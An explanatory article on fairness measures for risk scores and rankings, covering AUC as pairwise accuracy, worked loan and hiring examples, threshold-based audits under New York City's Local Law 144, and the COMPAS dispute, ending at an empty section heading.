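# Fairness criteria for risk scores and rankings: pairwise and area-under-the-curve measures beyond error rates at a threshold

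## Risk scores, thresholds and the area under the curve

A risk score is a number that a model gives to a person or an item, with higher numbers meaning a greater chance of some outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan, a patient having a disease or a defendant committing another crime. Banks consult these scores when making loans, hospitals when triaging patients and courts when deciding on bail. Fairness criteria for risk scores are statistical conditions that compare how well a score works for different groups, such as women and men or black and white defendants. The most familiar criteria compare the groups' error rates when a cut-off is used to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions.

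A score also ranks people, and much of its practical use depends on that ranking. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) gives several examples: cities send inspectors first to the places with the highest predicted risk, lenders charge more interest where they expect more defaults, and programmes for offenders match the amount of support to the risk of reoffending. For such uses, researchers have proposed criteria that test whether the ranking is equally accurate for each group.

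### From a score to a decision

Suppose eight people apply for a loan, four from group a and four from group b, and a model scores each of them from 0 to 100. The lender lends to all eight and waits to see who repays. A *positive* is a case with the outcome that the score should rank high, here repayment. A *negative* is a case without that outcome, here default.

| Score | Group | Outcome | True positive rate, threshold just below this score | False positive rate, same threshold |
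|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | b | repaid | 0.25 | 0 |
| 80 | a | repaid | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70 | b | defaulted | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60 | b | repaid | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 50 | a | defaulted | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 40 | a | repaid | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 | b | defaulted | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 20 | a | defaulted | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A *threshold* turns the score into a classifier: the lender treats everyone above the threshold as a positive and everyone else as a negative. With the threshold at 55, the applicants who scored 90, 80 and 60 are true positives, because the lender would accept them and they would repay. The applicant who scored 70 is a false positive, because the lender would accept them but they would default. The applicant who scored 40 is a false negative, because the lender would refuse them but they would have repaid. The remaining three, who scored 50, 30 and 20, are true negatives.

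The true positive rate is the share of all positives who score above the threshold, here three of four. The false positive rate is the share of all negatives who do, here one of four. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate. Newcomers often confuse the false positive rate, which is a share of the people who default, with the share of accepted applicants who default. At a threshold of 45, half of the defaulters are accepted, but they make up two in five of those accepted.

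Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 75, the lender rejects every defaulter but also two people who would have repaid. The best threshold depends on what each error costs, which the people building the score may not know yet. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon, 2020) describes a bank whose tolerance for risk varies, so it has to choose a scoring model before it knows what the threshold will be.

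### Ranking, and the curve that measures it

Bipartite ranking is the task of learning to order cases from two classes, positive and negative, so that the positives come above the negatives. Cheshire and Clémençon (2026) explain in *Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions* that classification is a local task, since it labels each new case, while ranking is a global one, since it has to sort any new batch with the positives on top. Lukasik, Menon and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* that the best possible order sorts people by their true probability of being positive, given the information the model has about them. Any other score that produces the same order ranks just as well, whether or not its values are probabilities.

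Ranking quality is usually shown with the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. For the eight applicants, the curve starts in the bottom left corner with a threshold above 90, where nobody gets a loan and both rates are zero. As the threshold drops past one applicant at a time, each repayer moves the curve up by a quarter and each defaulter moves it right by a quarter, because there are four of each. The last two columns of the table list the points on the curve. It goes up, up, right, up, right, up, right, right, and ends in the top right corner, where everyone gets a loan.

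The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the total area of the columns beneath the curve's steps to the right. Each column is a quarter wide and corresponds to one defaulter. The heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the AUC is (0.5 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.8125.

The area under the curve can also be found by counting pairs. Four repayers and four defaulters make 16 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer has the higher score in 13 of them. In the other three, the repayer scores 60 against the defaulter's 70, 40 against 70, and 40 against 50. The share of pairs in which the repayer scores higher is 13/16, or 0.8125, which matches the area calculated from the curve.

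This is no accident. When the threshold passes a defaulter, the height of the curve is the share of repayers whom it has already passed, in other words the share who outscore that defaulter. Adding up the columns averages this share over all the defaulters, and the average is the fraction of pairs in the right order. Ties need one more rule. If a repayer and a defaulter have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally, so that half of the small rectangle belonging to that pair lies beneath it. A tied pair therefore counts one half. In symbols, with S₊ the score of a random positive and S₋ that of a random negative:

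AUC = Pr(S₊ > S₋) + ½ · Pr(S₊ = S₋)

The share of correctly ordered pairs is also called *pairwise accuracy*. A perfect ordering has an AUC of 1, and an uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5.

The pairwise reading is older than machine learning's interest in fairness. In certain perception experiments an observer faces two stimuli and has to pick out the one that contains a signal, and the psychophysicists Green and Swets showed that the chance of a right answer equals the area under the curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, carried the idea into radiology. Their example has one reader rating the CT scans of 109 patients from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of these patients, 51 really had an abnormality and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs. The reader gave the abnormal scan the higher rating in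 2,487 pairs, the same rating in 310 and a lower one in 161. Counting ties as half gives 2,642 out of 2,958, or 0.893, and Hanley and McNeil got exactly that figure by measuring the area under the plotted curve. (A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had a slightly larger area, 0.911, because a scale with only five steps produces a lot of ties.)

The AUC depends on the scores only through their order. If the lender halved or squared all eight scores, the AUC would still be 0.8125. It also does not depend on how common positives are, which Lukasik and colleagues give as a reason for its popularity where one outcome is rare. If each defaulter in the table were replaced by ten identical ones, 130 of the 160 pairs would be in the right order, which is the same fraction.

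### Four distributions of scores

So far the groups have played no part. Dividing the applicants by group as well as by outcome yields four sets of scores:

| | Repaid (positive) | Defaulted (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 80, 40 | 50, 20 |
| Group b | 90, 60 | 70, 30 |

In a real population each cell holds thousands of people, whose scores form a distribution. Every measure of ranking accuracy below compares some of these four distributions, sometimes after pooling two of them. In the example, the 16 pairs of a repayer and a defaulter fall into four blocks of four. The score orders three of the four pairs correctly when both people belong to group a, three when both belong to group b, three when the repayer is from a and the defaulter from b, and all four when the repayer is from b and the defaulter from a. One can also compare people who had the same outcome. A repayer from a outscores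 a repayer from b in only one of four pairs, whereas if the two groups of repayers had the same score distribution, each would outscore the other equally often.

Vogel and colleagues showed that the AUC-based fairness conditions others had proposed separately all have the same form. Each condition requires two AUCs to be equal, and each AUC compares two of the four distributions or mixtures of them.

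In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the score, the group and the true outcome. An auditor can check such a criterion without access to the model, which is useful when a company keeps its formula secret. But two models that compute their scores in very different ways can look identical under the criterion, even if most people would consider one of those ways unfair.

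### Equalized odds, calibration and base rates

*Equalized odds* is the best-known criterion for decisions at a threshold. Hardt and colleagues define it as equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. *Equal opportunity* requires only equal true positive rates, so people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to. The invented score satisfies equalized odds at a threshold of 35, where both groups have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of one half. It fails at 55, where the true positive rate is one half for group a and 1 for group b, so checking a single threshold can mislead. Hardt and colleagues also extend the definition to scores, requiring the score to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. Equalized odds then holds whenever all groups share the same threshold.

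*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) defines *calibration within groups* for scores that serve as probabilities. Among the members of any one group with a score of 0.7, 70% must turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. A judge or a loan officer then has no reason to interpret the same score differently for different groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version, which requires only that people with the same score have the same chance of being positive in every group, whatever that chance is. This version also suits scores on an arbitrary scale, such as 1 to 10. Neither calibration nor a high AUC guarantees the other. For example, halving every score would ruin calibration in the stricter sense but leave the AUC unchanged.

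A group's *base rate* is the share of its members who are positive. It is one half for both groups of applicants above, but real groups often differ. Chouldechova studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had been scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. In those records, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Such differences put calibration in conflict with equal error rates across groups unless prediction is perfect.

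### Whether a high score is good for the person

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Readers are most likely to be confused by the direction of the score, because papers differ on which outcome they call positive. For Hardt and colleagues, a positive is someone with the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. Kallus and Zhou also link positives to opportunity or benefit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' discussion of courts, a positive is a defendant who is arrested again, and for Hanley and McNeil it is a patient with a disease.

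In analyses of COMPAS, Chouldechova counts reoffenders as positives, while Kallus and Zhou count people who do not reoffend. A defendant who never reoffends but whom the model rated as dangerous is therefore a false positive for Chouldechova and a false negative for Kallus and Zhou. Reversing both the labels and the scores swaps the two error rates but leaves the overall AUC unchanged, because every correctly ordered pair stays correctly ordered. Anyone who compares "false positive rates" from the two papers without noticing the different labels will draw the wrong conclusion about who bears the errors.

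The same prediction may help or hurt a person depending on its use, so always calling the good outcome positive does not settle the matter either. A high risk of reoffending can lead to a longer sentence or to extra help. As an example of the second, Chouldechova mentions a tool in the US federal courts, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk. From here on, the term "positive" is therefore neutral and means a case with the outcome that the score should rank high. A higher score always points towards a positive. Whether a high score helps or harms the person depends on the example, so it needs stating each time.

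## What error rates at a single threshold leave out

An auditor who checks equalized odds at one threshold learns how often the score misclassifies members of each group at that threshold. The case for checking more rests on two claims about practice and one mathematical fact. People use scores for more than yes-or-no decisions. When they do make yes-or-no decisions, they use different thresholds and change them over time. And equal error rates at one threshold don't determine how the score orders people above or below it.

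### Prices, queues and degrees of help

When a lender sets interest rates by score, every difference in score affects what borrowers pay, even among approved applicants. Kallus and Zhou cite work by Fuster and colleagues, who put machine-learned credit scores into an economic model of loan pricing. The results suggested that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be worse off. An auditor who looked only at approvals would miss any losses from higher interest rates.

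In criminal justice, most of the debate about risk scores has been about detention, which is a yes-or-no decision. But under the risk-needs-responsivity model, staff match support to risk, so two people both classed as "high risk" may get quite different amounts of help.

Doctors trying to prevent chronic disease also use risk scores to choose among treatments of very different intensity. Kallus and Zhou add that the estimated probability for an individual patient can be inaccurate, so a clinic may find it more useful to rank patients by risk than to rely on the probabilities.

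City inspectors work down a list. Nobody sets a threshold in advance: if the city can afford 200 visits this month, the threshold is whatever score the 200th place on the list happens to have. It falls when the city hires more inspectors and rises when more high-risk places join the list. (Inspection scores have a separate problem, which no choice of threshold would fix. Some proposals would feed them with residents' calls to 311, the complaints line in many American cities, and Kallus and Zhou warn that people choose whether to complain, which could skew where the inspectors go.)

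### Thresholds that vary

Even a yes-or-no decision may be made at different thresholds. Because a bank's tolerance for risk varies, Vogel and colleagues conclude that a fair score should lead to fair decisions at every threshold of interest, which may not include every possible threshold. A cautious bank will only use thresholds that few defaulters pass, so it doesn't need the score to be fair at lower ones.

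Kallus and Zhou also expect the relative harm of the two kinds of error to differ between punitive and supportive uses of a score, and the best threshold depends on that relative harm. If a model wrongly rates a harmless defendant as dangerous, the defendant may lose their liberty when a court uses the score to decide on detention, whereas a support programme that used the score would only waste a place.

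Hiring software can have even more thresholds, because one vendor sells the same tool to many firms. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that employers commonly set their own minimum score for a candidate to advance. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, its threshold also changes with each batch of applicants, just as the city's changes with its list of places to inspect.

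### Sixteen applicants

A hypothetical hiring tool scores sixteen applicants from 0 to 1. A positive is an applicant who would do the job well, and a high score helps the applicant.

| | Would do well (positive) | Would do badly (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.45, 0.42, 0.35 |
| Group B | 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.15, 0.12, 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, three of the four positives and one of the four negatives in each group pass. Both groups have a true positive rate of 3/4 and a false positive rate of 1/4, so equalized odds holds exactly. Now suppose another employer with fewer vacancies buys the tool and sets the threshold at 0.75. Three of the four positives from Group A still pass, but nobody from Group B does.

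| Threshold | Group A: true positive rate, false positive rate | Group B: true positive rate, false positive rate | People who pass, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3/4, 0 | 0, 0 | 3 and 0 |
| 0.65 | 3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 | 4 and 0 |
| 0.50 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 4 and 4 |
| 0.41 | 3/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 6 and 4 |
| 0.30 | 1, 1 | 3/4, 1/4 | 8 and 4 |

Equalized odds holds only at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.52, apart from those so extreme that everyone passes or nobody does. An auditor who tested only 0.5 would find no violation and would miss the one at 0.55.

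Checking the ranking within each group would not expose the problem either. In both groups, three of the positives outscore all four negatives and the fourth outscores just one, so 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the within-group AUC is 13/16. The problem appears in pairs that take one person from each group. A positive from Group A outscores a negative from Group B in 15 of 16 pairs, the exception being a positive who scored 0.40 and a negative who scored 0.52. A positive from Group B outscores a negative from Group A in only 9 of 16. Kallus and Zhou call these two shares the xAUC. The applicant from Group A who scored 0.70 would do the job badly but outranks every good applicant from Group B.

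How can equal error rates coexist with such a lopsided order? Equal rates at 0.5 fix only the number of positives and negatives in each group who score above 0.5. Consider the 16 pairs made up of a positive from one group and a negative from the other:

- Three positives are above the threshold and three negatives are below it, so 3 × 3 = 9 pairs must be in the right order.
- One positive is below the threshold and one negative is above it, so one pair must be in the wrong order.
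- In the other six pairs, both people are on the same side of the threshold, and either of them could have the higher score without changing any error rate.

The share of correctly ordered pairs can therefore lie anywhere from 9/16 to 15/16. The sixteen applicants reach both limits at once, because on each side of the threshold everyone from Group A outscores everyone from Group B. More generally, if both groups have a true positive rate of u and a false positive rate of v at the threshold, the share of pairs that the error rates leave undetermined is

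uv + (1 − u)(1 − v)

For u = 3/4 and v = 1/4, this comes to 6/16, or 0.375, which is also the largest possible gap between the two cross-group shares. For a much better classifier, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, the figure is 0.18. So a check at one threshold limits the order more tightly when the score separates positives from negatives well at that threshold, but a sizeable gap is still possible.

The numbers look even worse if the score sets a price. Suppose the sixteen people were borrowers, the positives were those who repay, and the lender reduced the interest rate in proportion to the score. Group B's repayers have an average score of 0.46 and Group A's defaulters have an average of 0.48, so Group B's repayers would be charged a slightly higher average interest rate than Group A's defaulters.

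### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023, requires a single-threshold test of automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor of a tool that selects people calculates the share of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two that the tool selects. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor uses the median score of the whole sample as a threshold. The *scoring rate* of a category is the share of its members who score above that median. The *impact ratio* is the category's scoring rate divided by that of the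 highest-scoring category.

The rule's example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of 76 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. The gap is wider when applicants are also split by race and ethnicity. 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, compared with 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33, although these groups have only 16 and 12 members. The law sets no minimum ratio, but people often compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact.

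This test compares the groups' pass rates, not their error rates. It does not depend on who would have done the job well, so the auditor does not need true outcomes, which employers lack for anyone they did not hire. Like a check of equalized odds at one threshold, it relies on a single point of the scale.

The invented hiring tool has a perfect impact ratio of 1.0, because four of the eight applicants in each group score above the median of 0.485, which is halfway between the two middle scores, 0.45 and 0.52. But the four highest scores all belong to Group A, so an employer who interviewed only the top four applicants would interview nobody from Group B.

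Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at Holistic AI, a firm that carries out such audits, made this criticism in their paper *Local Law 144* before the law took effect. The city's first draft had compared the groups' mean scores, and they argue that neither the mean nor the median can show how two distributions differ over their whole range. In one of their examples, both groups have normally distributed scores centred on 50, but one group's scores are spread much more widely. Comparing either the means or the medians gives a ratio of 1, however different the spreads are. With standard deviations of 2 and 18, about 13% of the wider group would score above 70 and practically nobody in the narrower group would. At a threshold of 30, the wider group is instead at a disadvantage, because about 13% of its members would fail while practically everyone in the narrower group would pass.

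They propose calculating the impact ratio at every possible cut, from selecting everyone to selecting almost nobody, and then summarizing the results by the average ratio and by the proportion of cuts at which the ratio is at least 0.8. A simple version for the sixteen applicants is to calculate the ratio when the employer takes the top one, the top two and so on up to all sixteen. Group B's ratio is at least 0.8 in only four of these cases, when the employer takes 8, 9, 15 or 16 people. Its average ratio is about 0.52, although its ratio at the median is 1.

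Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits conducted under the law, in 44 published reports from July 2023 to November 2024. They call the median an "unrealistic" threshold because employers set other thresholds. The rule also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the median of the pooled sample may not match any employer's actual threshold. A firm that has never used the tool can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

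Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law at the time of their study. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law remains in force. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, listed the law's requirements under a heading about "enforcement gaps". Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a more aggressive city agency with a new commissioner and a larger budget, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would presumably produce more audits, but they would still compare scores at the median.

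### Auditing the threshold in use

Defenders of threshold audits argue, with good reason, that a ranking harms people only through the decisions based on it, such as a refused loan or a missed interview. If an employer interviews everyone who scores above 0.5 and then discards the scores, the applicant from Group B with 0.55 gets the same interview as the applicant from Group A with 0.90. The figure of 9 in 16 then describes comparisons that nobody makes. On this view, the auditor should find out which threshold the employer uses and test that one.

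Filippi and colleagues accept this when the threshold is known. They had data from a recruitment company that scored candidates from 0 to 100 and passed those above 50. The company had trained ten models, and 77,460 candidates had given their gender and ethnicity. They tested each model once by gender and once by ethnicity, for twenty tests in total. In each test, they applied the four-fifths rule at the median and again at the company's threshold. The two results differed in four tests, all by ethnicity.

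| Model | Group whose verdict changed | Impact ratio at the median | Impact ratio at the real threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The first disagreement is minor, since the two ratios differ by about 0.014 and fall on either side of 0.8. In the other three, the ratios differ by more than 0.1. For models 3 and 5, the median test missed a disparity in the company's actual decisions, and for model 2 it flagged a disparity that was much smaller at the real threshold. These results come from one company, but its set-up was not unusual. Its threshold was in the middle of the scale, where one might have expected the median to be a fair substitute.

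These results support the defenders' reply and count against Local Law 144, which compares groups at the median score rather than at the threshold in use. They also show that an auditor who averages over every threshold may judge a score unfair because of differences at thresholds no employer would choose.

Later evidence that verdicts depend on the threshold is more limited. Gerchick and colleagues found reports in which the auditor had tested the same tool on the same data at several thresholds. In some, a group's selection rate changed with the threshold, and in others it stayed the same. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tested a face-recognition model that scores how alike two photographs are, where a positive is a pair of photographs of the same person. As the threshold rose, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst group fell from about 0.17 to about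 0.07. But Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, because the data had no demographic labels, and the gap shrank without any group's verdict changing from fair to unfair. The experiment mostly shows that gaps of this size can change with the threshold even between groups with no obvious link to race or sex.

So the reply holds only under fairly narrow conditions. The threshold has to be fixed and known, everyone who uses the score has to apply the same threshold, and what happens to people afterwards can't depend on how far above or below it they scored. A licensing exam with a legal pass mark comes close. The company in Filippi and colleagues' data may also qualify, as long as its recruiters don't look at the scores of people who pass.

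Most of the uses described above fail at least one of these conditions. Interest rates vary with the score across its whole range. The inspectors' threshold depends on the budget, and a vendor's audit has to serve customers who have not yet chosen their thresholds. New York's definition of an automated tool includes rankings and covers employers who weigh the score against other criteria, as long as the score counts for more than any other criterion. Such an employer may have no threshold to audit, and a firm that has one can change it between annual audits.

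An auditor can also test the range of thresholds that users are likely to choose, instead of a single threshold or the whole scale. Filippi and colleagues let the auditor give some thresholds more weight than others, so if an employer usually rejects nine candidates in ten, the ratio near that point counts the most. Pairwise measures don't require this choice, but because they summarize the whole scale, two groups can have equal areas under the curve and still get unequal decisions at the threshold in use. Choosing the range takes information that the public seldom has, and Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could require auditors to document the thresholds that employers set.

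## Equal ranking accuracy within each group

The simplest way to extend a fairness check from one threshold to the whole ranking is to calculate the AUC separately for each group and compare the results. The *within-group AUC* of group a, or AUC(a), uses only pairs in which both the positive and the negative belong to group a. The criterion requires this AUC to be equal across groups. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, call it "within-group pairwise equal accuracy" and extend it to graded outcomes such as star ratings. For those, accuracy is the share of same-group pairs with different ratings in which the model scores the better-rated item higher.

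Both invented scores satisfy the criterion because, within each group, the loan score orders three of the four pairs correctly and the hiring tool orders 13 of 16.

### The COMPAS dispute

The criterion became prominent through an argument about COMPAS. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the tool's scores in Broward County. A positive here is a defendant who reoffends, which ProPublica measured by a new arrest within two years. A high score can harm the defendant because judges may consult it when deciding whom to release. Scores run from 1 to 10. The vendor, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, and ProPublica treated everyone above 4 as "higher risk".

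ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports error rates that differed greatly by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe responded with a paper in which Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) claimed to demonstrate "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity requires that people scored above a risk threshold reoffend at the same rate in every group. Accuracy equity concerns the ranking, and Kallus and Zhou equate it with equal AUC within each group.

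| | Black defendants | White defendants | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | ProPublica |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | ProPublica |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% | Northpointe |
| Share of those rated low risk who did not reoffend | 65% | 71% | Northpointe |

ProPublica had already published evidence of equal ranking accuracy. It calculated the concordance, a measure similar to the AUC that also accounts for how soon people reoffend, and got 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for black defendants. An earlier validation study by Northpointe had found 69% and 67%.

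ProPublica's own counts show that these findings are compatible. If "low" and "higher" are treated as a score with only two values, the AUC is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2. This gives (1 + 0.720 − 0.448) / 2 = 0.636 for black defendants and (1 + 0.523 − 0.235) / 2 = 0.644 for white defendants. The two groups have similar ROC curves, but the same threshold falls at different places on them. Black defendants had higher scores both among people who reoffended and among people who did not, so they had a higher true positive rate and a higher false positive rate at a threshold between 4 and 5.

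ProPublica also argued that the test worked differently by race, citing likelihood ratios. A higher-risk rating multiplied the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants but only 1.61 for black defendants. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which normally falls as one moves up a ROC curve. It would therefore differ even if both groups had the same curve. A low-risk rating, by contrast, was more informative about black defendants, multiplying their odds by 0.51, compared with 0.62 for white defendants.

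Northpointe complained that counting "medium" scores as higher risk had inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity grew to about three to one when only "high" scores counted as higher risk. It also objected that Northpointe had smoothed its ROC curves, even though the score has only ten values, and that the smoothing hid differences between the races.

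The deeper disagreement was about whose point of view matters. According to ProPublica, Northpointe dismissed the misclassified defendants as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge sees a score without knowing who will reoffend, so wants to know how often people with that score do. A defendant who won't reoffend has more reason to care how often COMPAS rates such people as dangerous. ProPublica took the defendant's side, but in the same reply it confused the two quantities, saying that the tool had misclassified 45% of the black defendants it rated higher-risk. The correct figure was 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants.

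Hamilton, writing in the *UC Davis Law Review Online* in 2019, points out that Northpointe owned COMPAS and preferred the statistics with the smaller racial gaps. But Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who did not have that interest, defended the tool on similar grounds in a separate rebuttal to ProPublica, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016. They tested for racial bias partly by comparing the AUCs for black and white defendants, reasoning that base rates do not affect the AUC. They also denied that a difference in average scores is itself bias, and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

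### When only comparisons within a group make sense

One reason to compare people or items only within their own group is label quality. Narasimhan and colleagues observed that raters are sometimes more accurate and consistent when they compare items of the same kind. If people choose which videos to rate, sports fans will mostly rate sports videos and keen cooks will mostly rate cooking shows. Both may rate them well, but nobody has reliably judged whether a given cooking show is better than a given football match. For the same reason, the builders of a music ranking system might want it to be as accurate for jazz as for country without setting any requirement for how it ranks jazz against country.

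In another of their examples, jazz lovers give every recording four or five stars, while classical critics use the whole scale and rarely give a five. A jazz recording with four stars may be no better than a classical one with three, but the order of the ratings within each genre is still informative. A model trained to minimize squared error would also tend to concentrate on classical music, where the ratings vary more and so produce larger errors. Requiring equal pairwise accuracy within each genre counters this tendency.

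This argument works less well for yes-or-no outcomes such as rearrest. A study of another risk tool, which ProPublica cites, raised the possibility that bias in the justice system distorts the measurement of reoffending. Suppose a quarter of the recorded reoffenders in one group had done nothing that would get members of the other group arrested, and their scores resembled those of their own group's non-reoffenders. A true AUC of 0.80 would then be measured as 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.725. False positives in the arrest records mix the two classes and lower the within-group AUC, whereas generous star ratings don't change the order within a genre.

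Some rankings also never place one group against another, so a test within each group leaves out no cross-group pairs. LinkedIn, for example, shows each member a separate list of recommended items, and members do not compete with one another for places on a list. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) compared the average quality of these lists by the viewer's race or ethnicity, which they estimated mainly from surnames and locations. Their deployed test uses NDCG, which compares a list with the best possible order and gives the most weight to the top. On one recommendation system they found no statistically significant difference between groups.

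### A penalty on everyone in one group

Requiring equal AUC within each group has a serious weakness when one score, and often one threshold, applies to everyone, as with defendants and loan applicants. Applying any strictly increasing function, such as halving or subtracting 20, to the scores of group b only does not change the order within that group, so AUC(b) stays the same.

In the example with eight loan applicants, a high score favors acceptance. Group b's repayers scored 90 and 60, and its defaulters scored 70 and 30. If the lender halves these scores, the repayers have 45 and 30, and the defaulters have 35 and 15. The repayer still scores higher in three of the four repayer-defaulter pairs, so group b's AUC is still 3/4, the same as that of group a, whose scores did not change. But at a threshold of 55, the lender accepted three of group b's four applicants before the halving, including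 both repayers, and accepts none after it. Subtracting 1,000 points from everyone in group b would also leave the two AUCs equal.

The same invariance makes the measure suitable for raters who use different scales. An auditor should ignore a shift between the jazz fans' and the classical critics' ratings if it arises only because they use the stars differently, but should not ignore a shift that arises because a lender marks down everyone in one group. The within-group AUC cannot distinguish the two cases.

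Accuracy equity therefore could not settle the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica complained that black defendants who did not reoffend had higher scores than white defendants who did not reoffend. Adding two points to every black defendant's score would widen that gap without changing either group's AUC, provided the scale had room for the extra points. Kallus and Zhou, who compare defendants across races in their reanalysis of the COMPAS data, make the same criticism of relying on within-group accuracy.

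Northpointe had a partial answer, because it also claimed that scores had similar meanings for both races, which a uniform penalty on one group would normally upset. In the loan example, an applicant from group b whose score was halved from 90 to 45 would be as likely to repay as before, so checking calibration within groups would reveal the penalty. Checking both calibration and within-group AUC is therefore a much better test than checking the AUC alone, although passing both does not guarantee equal error rates.

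### Risks that are easy or hard to tell apart

The criterion can also fail when nothing is wrong with the score. Suppose a score equals each borrower's true chance of repaying, and half the borrowers in each of two groups repay. In the first group, half the borrowers have a chance of 0.1 and half have a chance of 0.9. In the second, half have a chance of 0.4 and half 0.6.

| | First group: 0.1 or 0.9 | Second group: 0.4 or 0.6 |
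|---|---|---|
| Repayers with the higher score | 90% | 60% |
| Defaulters with the higher score | 10% | 40% |
| Pairs in the right order | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Tied pairs | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| AUC | 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 | 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60 |

The AUCs differ by 0.30 although the base rates are equal and the score is perfectly calibrated. No other score could rank the second group better using the same information, because its members are similar in risk. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying will often default while someone with a 40% chance repays.

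The AUC of such a score depends directly on how spread out the risks are. Draw two random members of a group, with chances r and r′, where r is the larger. The probability that only the first repays is r(1 − r′), and the probability that only the second repays is r′(1 − r). The difference between these is r − r′. On average, then, correctly ordered pairs exceed wrongly ordered ones by D, the mean difference in risk between two random members. When half the group repays, two random members have different outcomes half the time. Dividing D by one half gives the excess as a share of those pairs, and so

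AUC = ½ + D

In the first group, two random members have the same risk half the time and differ by 0.8 otherwise, so D is 0.4. In the second group, D is 0.1. (The formula changes when the base rate is not one half, which gives groups with different base rates another reason to have different AUCs.)

Such a gap can still reflect a problem, because "true chance" here means the chance given what the lender knows, and the lender may know less about one group. Suppose the second group also consists of people whose chances of repaying are 0.1 or 0.9, but their credit files are so poor that they indicate the right type only 62.5% of the time. Among people whose files look good, 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6 will repay, and among the rest 0.4 will. The score is again exactly calibrated and its AUC is again 0.60. Here the files need fixing, because reliable borrowers in the second group get lower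 scores than better files would give them. The AUC is the same in both cases, so an auditor needs to find out why the risks are bunched together.

### Interpreting a gap

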